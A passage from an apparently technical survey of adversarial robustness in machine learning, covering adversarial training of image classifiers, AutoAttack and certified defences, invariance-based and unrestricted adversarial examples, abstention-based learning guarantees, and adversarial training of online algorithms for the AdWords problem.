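loss on the original image + β · max_δ KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The adversary looks for the change to the image that most alters the network's prediction, regardless of the correct label. The weight β sets the importance of steady predictions relative to accuracy on unaltered images.

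Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original picture and 0.6 on the altered one, and the rest goes to one other label. The ordinary loss on the original picture is 0.105. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. With β = 3, the total is 0.78, of which 0.68 comes from the change in the prediction. Standard adversarial training would use only the loss on the altered picture, which is 0.51.

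A higher β does not always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several values of β. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and fell to 70.7% with β = 6. Earlier work found that β = 5 was best for a different type of network, so developers have to tune β for each design.

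### Generated images and larger networks

The biggest gains in recent years have come from more training images. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce millions of new images in the style of CIFAR-10, each with a known class. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. They had 50 million generated images and varied the share of these in the training data.

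| Share of generated images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both kinds of accuracy improved by about 17 points, so a shortage of data caused at least part of the apparent conflict between them. The network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the best mixture. Wu and colleagues also dropped early stopping and tested the final version of each network.

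Increasing network size and training time added less. With 2,000 rounds of training, using a network with several times as many parameters raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2%. Tripling the smaller network's training time gave 72.5%. Training the larger network for 10,000 rounds gave 75.0%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They used these laws to find where earlier projects had used computation inefficiently. Their best network trained on an extra 300 million generated images. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the leading networks are often very large and come from industrial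 laboratories, and asks how much longer extra computation can keep raising the scores. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that it still helps, but that each additional point takes a lot of computation.

### Why a defence needs strong attacks

Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.7, measured against FGSM alone. This figure can't be right, because an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

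Some defences defeat gradient searches without removing the harmful inputs. For instance, a defence might round internal signals, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere and leaves PGD no direction to follow. An attacker can still find the same failures by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

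AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the network's classification. The fourth tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, so it can expose defences that only hide their gradients. A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

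RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack. To enter, a network must have useful gradients, give the same answer whenever it sees the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks and rank networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

AutoAttack can overstate robustness, as it did for MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training by removing small deviations in its internal signals. Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise its score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

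For more conventional networks, AutoAttack seems hard to beat under the l-infinity norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built their own combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 networks not used to choose the attacks. At the usual l-infinity radii, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. Under the l-2 norm, their attacks were stronger by an average of 1.5 points and lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. When they varied the l-2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking, so a ranking at one radius may not hold at another.

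### Measured and certified robustness

Even the strongest attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. A lower limit comes from certificates, which prove that no allowed change to a given image can alter the model's answer. If attacks succeed on 300 of 1,000 test images and proofs cover another 500, robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%, because the other 200 images are unresolved.

For a linear classifier, the certificate is a short calculation. The classifier with weights (2, −1) had a worst-case margin of 0.1 at radius 0.3, so no change within that radius can fool it on that example. For a deep network, a program can pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. If two inputs each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The program repeats this up to the final scores, and certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct label is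 above the highest possible score for every other label. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the program may fail to certify an image that is safe.

Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. If a classifier gives the same label to at least a share p of an image's noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no l-2 change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the most common label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit, called the certified radius, is about 0.58. A program must estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the developers choose in advance.

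Adversarial training with PGD does not by itself prove that a model is robust. RobustBench scores therefore show only how well models withstand the attacks used to test them, and a better attack can lower those scores.

### Current results and the cost in ordinary accuracy

The best published results appear to be from 2024 and 2025. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% on unaltered images, though their robust accuracy figure comes from AutoAttack alone.

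For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual radius is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top network scores 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on unaltered images. That network uses MeanSparse, and Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack might lower its score, as happened on CIFAR. Bunzel also notes that in July 2026 the newest network on RobustBench still dated from 2024.

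Adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% in 2017 to about 75%. An adversary who may change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range can still make the best of these networks misclassify a quarter of the images.

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network would be on the same task. Bunzel compared the accuracy of each of the 186 robust networks in the four main RobustBench rankings with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and that of the best ordinary network on record.

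| Test images and perturbation set | Robust networks | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Points below a similar ordinary network | Points below the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

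Comparing with similar networks gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, since the best ordinary networks also have better designs. The estimate is rough, because Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 networks and used a related design for nearly all the rest. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0 points and the others barely change.

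These averages include many older networks, but even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the l-infinity norm average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. The robust networks therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes on these images. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary one.

### Changes that the training did not cover

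A network trained at one radius is at least as accurate at smaller ones. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy on MNIST drop sharply just past the training radius of 0.3.

Adversarial training also helps against random changes, which the previous section's probabilistic methods target directly. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually gave more resistance to random changes than methods designed for that purpose, but those methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images and overfitted less.

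Robustness in one norm carries over unevenly to others. Scionis and colleagues tested networks under three norms, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The l-1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, so an l-1 radius of 12 lets an adversary switch 12 of an image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other. AutoAttack gave these robust accuracies:

| Norm used in training | l-1, radius 12 | l-2, radius 0.5 | l-infinity, radius 8/255 |
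|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| l-2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| l-1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| All three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The top two rows are the fairest comparison, because those networks share a design and come from the same research group. Training in the l-infinity norm left the network with almost no robustness to l-1 changes, which concentrate on a few pixels. The network trained on all three norms had more balanced results, but the l-2 network scored higher in every column. Differences in how the networks were trained may explain this, but training on more norms does not guarantee a better result in each.

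The mismatch can be just as severe on ImageNet. One network with 39.1% robust accuracy at the usual l-infinity radius of 4/255 had only 2.2% at an l-2 radius of 3. An l-2 change of that size moves each value by about 2/255 if it is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, which is well inside the l-infinity limit. But it can also be concentrated on 1% of the values, moving each of them by about 20/255, five times the limit.

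Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 types of attack, including fog, snow, blur and compression as well as the three norms. A CIFAR-10 network trained only in the l-infinity norm averaged 33.5% accuracy across them, with the three norms given half the weight. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the other attacks so that most left this network between 20% and 60% accurate, so this baseline partly reflects their choices.

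Ten further rounds of training on all 21 types of attack raised the average to between 51% and 52%, without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Generating every type at each update took about 13 hours, while generating only one type each time took 40 minutes and gave almost the same result. However, training on fog-like or other visual distortions often reduced robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, although training on those perturbations helped against most distortions. The tests used the same types of attack as the training, so they don't measure how the network would handle a new type.

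Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, work out when robustness should extend to attacks the developers did not anticipate. If the attacks considered in training include every attack available to the real adversary, the worst-case loss will be no higher than it was in training; otherwise, it may be higher by an unknown amount.

Dai and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this increase. They split the network into a part that computes features (internal measurements of the image) and a final part that turns them into label scores. For each image, they take the largest distance between the features of any two versions that the real adversary could produce. The upper limit is the average of these distances, multiplied by two constants for how sharply the scores and the loss respond.

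The developers can't compute that average without knowing the real adversary. They can reduce the feature change over the set they do know, and Dai and colleagues found that this often improved accuracy against new attacks. The improvement is guaranteed only if small feature changes in the known set imply small ones in the larger set. With ordinary training, the known set contains only the original image, so the feature change there is zero for every network and can't be used to predict the change in the larger set.

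### Robust classifiers and human categories

Within the perturbation set, adversarial training makes a classifier behave more like a person, who would not notice the changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resemblance extends to images outside the set in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of them gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

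On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each person had to pick one of the two classifiers' answers, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. A classifier whose categories resembled people's could still have scored well above the others, but none did.

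Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures, which makes the comparison fairer. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often than the others. The training objective only constrains a classifier's answers near natural images. These pictures lay outside those regions, but most people still agreed on what they saw.

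## What happens to the correct label when perturbations grow

Adversarial training gives every altered example the label of the original. The larger the radius, the more often that label is wrong. Once the radius passes 0.5, every MNIST digit can become the uniform grey image that Mądry and colleagues described. If the classifier labels that image "1", every other digit counts as an error. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

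A grey image has no correct digit. An altered image that clearly shows a different digit is a worse problem, because training then rewards the classifier for a wrong answer.

### Small changes that alter the true class

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a picture of a 3 is changed to show a 5 but the classifier still labels it "3". In an ordinary adversarial example, the picture still shows a 3 but the classifier's label changes.

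Rounding each pixel to black or white makes MNIST easy to defend, but it also makes this failure easy to produce. A person can see a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.4, but rounding erases it. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example in which pictures of a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding.

The same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Their program took a test digit and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to look more like that match, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a different digit from the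 original.

| Change to the digit | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 of 784 on average), automated | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The top two figures are rough, since the text of the 2019 paper gives 48% and 14% for the same attacks.

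Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network, whose developers had proved that on at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its output from the original label. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

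It is harder to show that robust training causes the problem. In the 2020 paper, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the successfully altered digits at radius 0.3, while a network trained with PGD agreed on none. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network also scored 0%, so the comparison depends on which ordinary network is used. Tramèr and colleagues have better evidence from a series of networks trained with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people, and even training at radii below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

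The MNIST radius of 0.3 is already too large for some digits, but the usual limits for colour photographs look safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print. Wrong labels therefore probably have little effect on the robust accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

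However, no single radius suits every change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l-2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier trained to keep its label under all changes of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one trained at a smaller radius may fail on imperceptible changes.

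A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could classify every image correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest.

### Why ordinary accuracy gives no warning

A classifier trained at too large a radius can still score well on unaltered test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The true class depends only on the sign of a measurement x₁, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second measurement, x₂, is +1 or −1. It is barely related to the class outside the dataset, but it matches the class in, say, 95% of the collected data because people tidied the data while collecting it.

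At a radius of 0.6, the adversary can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses x₁ has a robust accuracy of 0%, while one that uses x₂ has 95%. Training therefore favours x₂, and the test data doesn't reveal that this is a mistake, because people tidied it in the same way as the training data. The number of bright pixels may be such a feature in MNIST, where it helps to identify an 8 and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel.

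One remedy is to vary properties of the input that should not affect the label. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended network.

### The limiting case

Suppose 60% of examples belong to class A and 40% to class B, and the adversary may replace any input with any other but must keep the original label. Take any classifier that predicts A for some input a and B for some input b. The adversary replaces every example of class A with b and every example of class B with a. The classifier then mislabels every example, so its robust error is 1.

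Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can do better. Always answering "A" gives an error of 0.4, and always answering "B" gives 0.6, so the best possible classifier answers "A" for every input. Neither a larger network nor more data changes this.

Cross-entropy gives the same result. If p and q are the lowest and highest probabilities a network ever assigns to A, its worst-case loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − q). Since q is at least p, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 when both equal 0.6, which means the network outputs the class frequencies for every input.

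Jacobsen and colleagues use the constant classifier to show that robustness alone is a poor goal. This classifier has no ordinary adversarial examples, because its output never changes, but it has many invariance-based ones, where the correct label changes and the output doesn't. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained also gave every input the same answer, but a larger network solved that problem. In the limiting case, the inherited labels make the task impossible for a network of any size, so training against an adversary with this much freedom requires another source of labels.

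### Unrestricted adversarial examples

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label but the classifier labels differently. The image need not resemble any existing picture.

To construct one, they used an image generator that takes a requested class and a list of random numbers. Their program keeps the class fixed, for example at 3, and adjusts the numbers until the classifier under attack outputs a different class. It also keeps the numbers near their random starting values, which makes the results more varied, and favours images that a separate classifier still classifies as a 3.

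The requested class is only a provisional label, so five paid raters looked at each image and their majority vote decided the final label. Raters could also answer that the image showed no valid digit. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

In 85.2% of attempts against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack produced an image that the network misclassified and the raters confirmed as the requested digit. The best published attack within the perturbation set succeeded in 10.4% of attempts. Against a network certified for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, constructed images succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and perturbations in at most 5.8%. The certificate still holds, because it never covered constructed images. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since Song and colleagues could search for images that suited the attack, whereas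 a perturbation attack has to start from given test images.

About one constructed image in seven did not show the requested digit. Using the requested digits as labels would therefore train the classifier on wrong labels, and the search makes these errors more common because it looks for images that the classifier labels differently from the requested digit. Raters can correct the labels, but adversarial training needs fresh examples at every update. At five judgements per image, a single pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would require 300,000 judgements.

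In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues launched a contest that also relied on human judgement. Defenders submitted a classifier to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image that was unambiguously one or the other. The classifier could decline to answer hard images, but it had to answer most ordinary ones and make no confident mistakes. Excluding ambiguous images makes the labels reliable but leaves borderline cases untested.

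Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in the same year that most research on adversarial examples studied games with no clear connection to a real security problem. Real attackers can often choose their own starting point, and many don't care whether anyone notices the change. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who get explicit images past filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. The image is still explicit, so its correct label stays the same, even though the change is far outside any small perturbation set.

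Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed a compromise in 2020. They kept the starting example and its label but measured distance by comparing a neural network's internal signals for two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. Training against this perceptual perturbation set improved robustness to several kinds of attack not used in training. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a perceptual distance that never went wrong would already be a perfect classifier. If so, some labels inside such a set will still be wrong.

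### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

A developer may want a classifier to be robust to every change that people can't see, but be unable to specify that set of changes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what a learner can achieve if it can find out about the allowed changes only by querying an attacker. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example. A perfect attacker either returns an allowed change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

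Their simplest algorithm is close to ordinary adversarial training. It queries the attacker on each training example and updates the classifier on every successful attack, using the original label. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner while keeping all its labels consistent with some rule in the class. For example, suppose each rule labels numbers above a cutoff "yes" and numbers below it "no", and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The adversary asks about the middle of the remaining range and declares the learner's answer wrong, which halves the range. It can force ten mistakes this way, so the dimension is 10. If the cutoff can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving the range forever, so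 the dimension is infinite.

Montasser and colleagues prove that, when some rule in the class makes no errors under attack, their algorithm needs a number of training examples proportional to the Littlestone dimension and a number of questions proportional to its square. A more complicated algorithm can use fewer examples but may need exponentially more questions. Every algorithm depends to some extent on the Littlestone dimension, so a class is learnable in this way only if the dimension is finite.

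With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if the attacker does not adapt. If the learner can keep updating after deployment, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is ten for the 1,024 cutoffs. This requires someone to notice each attack and supply the correct label.

All these results assume that the inherited label is correct. In the limiting case above, every rule makes some errors, so the main theorem does not apply. Another theorem guarantees an error close to the best possible, which in this case is 0.4, the error from always giving the same answer.

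Developers often know something about the perturbation set, for example that it is an l-infinity set of unknown radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies families like this, in which each set contains the smaller ones. If some rule makes no errors under the true set, a learner can succeed from training examples alone, without querying an attacker. The requirement on the class of rules is also weaker, since only its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way) must be finite. Cutoffs on the real line, for example, have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

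Lechner and colleagues assume access to a tool that finds the largest set in the family for which some rule still fits all the training data. In the example with x₁ and x₂, this tool could return a radius at which the true class has already changed. The result would count as a success under the theorem, because answers are scored against the original label.

### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

When test inputs can be anything, a classifier that must always answer can have no useful guarantee. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, an adversary who finds one misclassified input can submit it repeatedly. They therefore let the classifier abstain, and let it see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before choosing which ones to abstain on. They assume that one fixed rule gives the correct label in both training and testing, and that this rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension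 d.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs.

Because the true rule is always among the candidates, the search stops only once h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it should rarely abstain on new inputs of the same kind.

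In the main theorem, n test inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the adversary then replaces as many as it likes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gets at most a share ε\* of the final test inputs wrong, and abstains on at most a share ε\* of the original ones, where

ε\* = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For rules that output "yes" only inside one interval on a line, d is 2. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 7.6%. With a million of each, it is about 0.9%. For a large neural network, d is so high that the limit usually exceeds 100% and therefore provides no guarantee.

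Under the theorem, the classifier may reject any number of the adversary's inputs, even all of them. This is acceptable for an image filter that can send doubtful cases to a person, but the theorem is little help for a system that has to act on every input.

The fixed labelling rule is also essential. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that learning is impossible unless training and test labels are related in some way. If the best rule in the class is still wrong on a share η of the examples, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When that share is one per cent, the total can therefore be something like ten per cent. A more recent bound, from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), includes several times the best rule's training error.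 *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea beyond classification to systems that imitate an expert and can hand control back when conditions change.

### Abstaining when inputs arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input before a whole batch has arrived. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary may insert any number of its own. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. It is penalized for every wrong answer, but for abstaining only when the input is ordinary. The learner is never told which inputs the adversary inserted.

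Without the right to abstain, an adversary could force endless mistakes even with a single unknown cutoff. With it, and with knowledge of the distribution of ordinary inputs, very few are necessary. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner that over T rounds makes at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

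mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most 2T/β ordinary inputs, for any β the developer chooses. For a single cutoff, a million rounds and β equal to a million, this means at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

The learner tracks the rules that fit all the labels so far. For a single cutoff, these rules leave a range where the correct label is still uncertain. While the range is wide, the learner predicts the label that would leave more of it if correct, so a mistake removes a large part. Once ordinary inputs rarely fall inside the range, the learner can abstain there. For general classes, Blanchard and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty with a score that starts below (1 + β)^d, never drops below 1, and loses at least a quarter of its value with each mistake, which limits the number of mistakes.

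If the learner does not know the distribution, the guarantee is much weaker. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, against an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance, the best possible balance is roughly √(dT) mistakes and as many abstentions on ordinary inputs. For a single cutoff (d = 1) and a million rounds (T), that is about a thousand of each.

Even here, the adversary chooses only the inputs and can't falsify the labels. Someone or something must label inputs that nobody has seen before. In one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a computer does this automatically. It guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early, then evaluates the condition to get the correct label. The evaluation works equally well on an input that an adversary wrote from scratch.

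## Why a worst-case algorithm must be trained on complete new instances

For many planning problems, a computer can work out the best possible result on any input, so an adversary can generate inputs from scratch without anyone having to label them. The advertising problem that Zuzic and colleagues studied is one example.

### Online algorithms and the competitive ratio

An online algorithm must decide on each request before seeing the next, and it can't change its decisions later. In the AdWords advertising problem, a search engine has one slot to sell each time somebody searches. Every advertiser starts with a fixed budget and bids for each slot as it arrives. The search engine gives the slot to one advertiser, who pays their bid, or whatever is left of their budget if that is less. The search engine aims to earn as much as possible over the whole sequence of searches.

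Zuzic and colleagues explain the difficulty with two advertisers, A and B, who each have a budget of 1. Both bid 1 for the first slot, and the algorithm gives it to A. Then a second slot arrives for which A bids 1 and B bids nothing. A has no money left, so the total revenue is 1. Anyone who knew both slots in advance would have sold the first to B and the second to A, for 2. Giving the first slot to B is no safer, because B might be the only bidder for the second.

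The best result with the whole input known, here 2, is the offline optimum. It serves as the reference value, and the algorithm's ratio on this instance is 1/2. The competitive ratio is the lowest such ratio over all possible instances. (When the aim is to minimise a cost, it is the highest.)

The same difficulty arises when each bid is small compared with the budget. Suppose A and B each have 100 to spend, both bid 1 for each of the first 100 slots, and only A bids for the next 100. An algorithm that gives the first 100 slots to A earns 100 out of a possible 200. One that splits them evenly can still sell 50 more to A, so it earns 150, for a ratio of 0.75. Some algorithms therefore do much better than others when later bids are unknown, and training might find them.

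### From unlimited perturbations to new instances

Zuzic and colleagues give their reason for constructing whole instances very briefly. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A competitive ratio covers every instance, so the adversary must be able to reach every instance.
2. An adversary that may change an example without limit can turn any instance into any other.
3. The worst instance it can reach is then the same from every starting example, so the starting example no longer matters.
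4. A smaller perturbation set around sample instances can leave out the hard ones.

The claim about coverage is true by definition, but "every instance" usually means every instance that meets certain conditions. The best possible guarantee for AdWords is 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the offline optimum, and it assumes that every bid is small compared with the budget. The two-slot example does not meet this condition because one bid uses up a whole budget.

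Whether the adversary can turn any instance into any other depends on how one describes an instance. In the experiments by Zuzic and colleagues, each instance is a table of 25 slots by 5 advertisers, with every bid between 0 and 1. Two bids never differ by more than 1, so an "unlimited" perturbation needs an l-infinity radius of only 1 to turn any table into any other. If every bid in the starting table is 0.5, a radius of 0.5 is enough.

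Changing the bids in a table can't add a slot or an advertiser. The number of advertisers matters because, with only one, an algorithm that sells it every slot matches the offline optimum whatever the bids. A table can represent a shorter sequence if the bids for the unused slots are zero, but it can't represent a longer one. Zuzic and colleagues note that better ratios than 63% are possible on small instances, so the worst table of one size may be easier than the worst larger table. To cover every instance, an adversary would also have to choose the size and the budgets. In most of their experiments both were fixed, with a budget of 5 for each advertiser.

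The starting example drops out of the inner maximisation because, when x + δ can be any instance,

max_δ L(θ, x + δ) = max_z L(θ, z)

where z ranges over all instances. The right-hand side does not contain x, so averaging it over a training set changes nothing, and the objective becomes min_θ max_z L(θ, z). This works only if the loss does not depend on x in some other way. In image classification it does, through the label inherited from x. In AdWords, a program can run the algorithm on z and compute the offline optimum for z, so nothing from the original example remains.

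The equation also concerns the true maximum, whereas the result of a search that stops at a local maximum still depends on where the search began. Zuzic and colleagues therefore restart their adversary, a network that turns random numbers into a table of bids, many times during training.

A small example shows how a limited perturbation set can miss the hard instances. Suppose an algorithm gives each slot to the advertiser who would pay the most for it, and to A if there is a tie. A and B again have budgets of 1, and in the starting instance both bid 1 for both slots. The worst instances within various l-infinity radii are:

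| Radius | First slot, bids of A and B | Second slot, bids of A and B | Revenue | Offline optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

A developer who tested this algorithm at a radius of 0.25 would conclude that it never loses more than 14% of the possible revenue, but it can lose half.

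The gap tends to be wider for larger tables. The standard hard instances of AdWords contain only bids of 0 and 1. If all 125 bids in a 25-by-5 table are random, the chance that every bid is within 0.9 of the corresponding bid in a particular hard table is 0.9¹²⁵, or about two in a million. This overstates the problem somewhat, because tables close to a hard one may be almost as hard. But Zuzic and colleagues found that random tables were easy for the standard algorithms. A developer who knows the hard instances could start from those and use a small radius, but Zuzic and colleagues meant their method to work without such knowledge.

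### Why the score must be relative

An adversary with this much freedom needs a carefully chosen score. If it only minimises revenue, it will set every bid to zero. Every algorithm then earns nothing, so training on that instance cannot distinguish better algorithms from worse ones.

Comparing revenue with the offline optimum solves this, but one can compare them by subtraction or by division, and the adversary's choice may depend on which. Consider three possible instances:

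| Instance | Revenue | Offline optimum | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bids are zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| The two-slot example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A long sequence, handled fairly well | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.9 |

An adversary picks the first row if it minimises revenue, the long sequence if it maximises the difference, and the two-slot example if it minimises the ratio. The ratio stays the same when all bids and budgets double, so an instance can't look hard just because it involves more money. The all-zero instance needs a special rule, such as counting its ratio as 1, which gives the adversary no reason to choose it.

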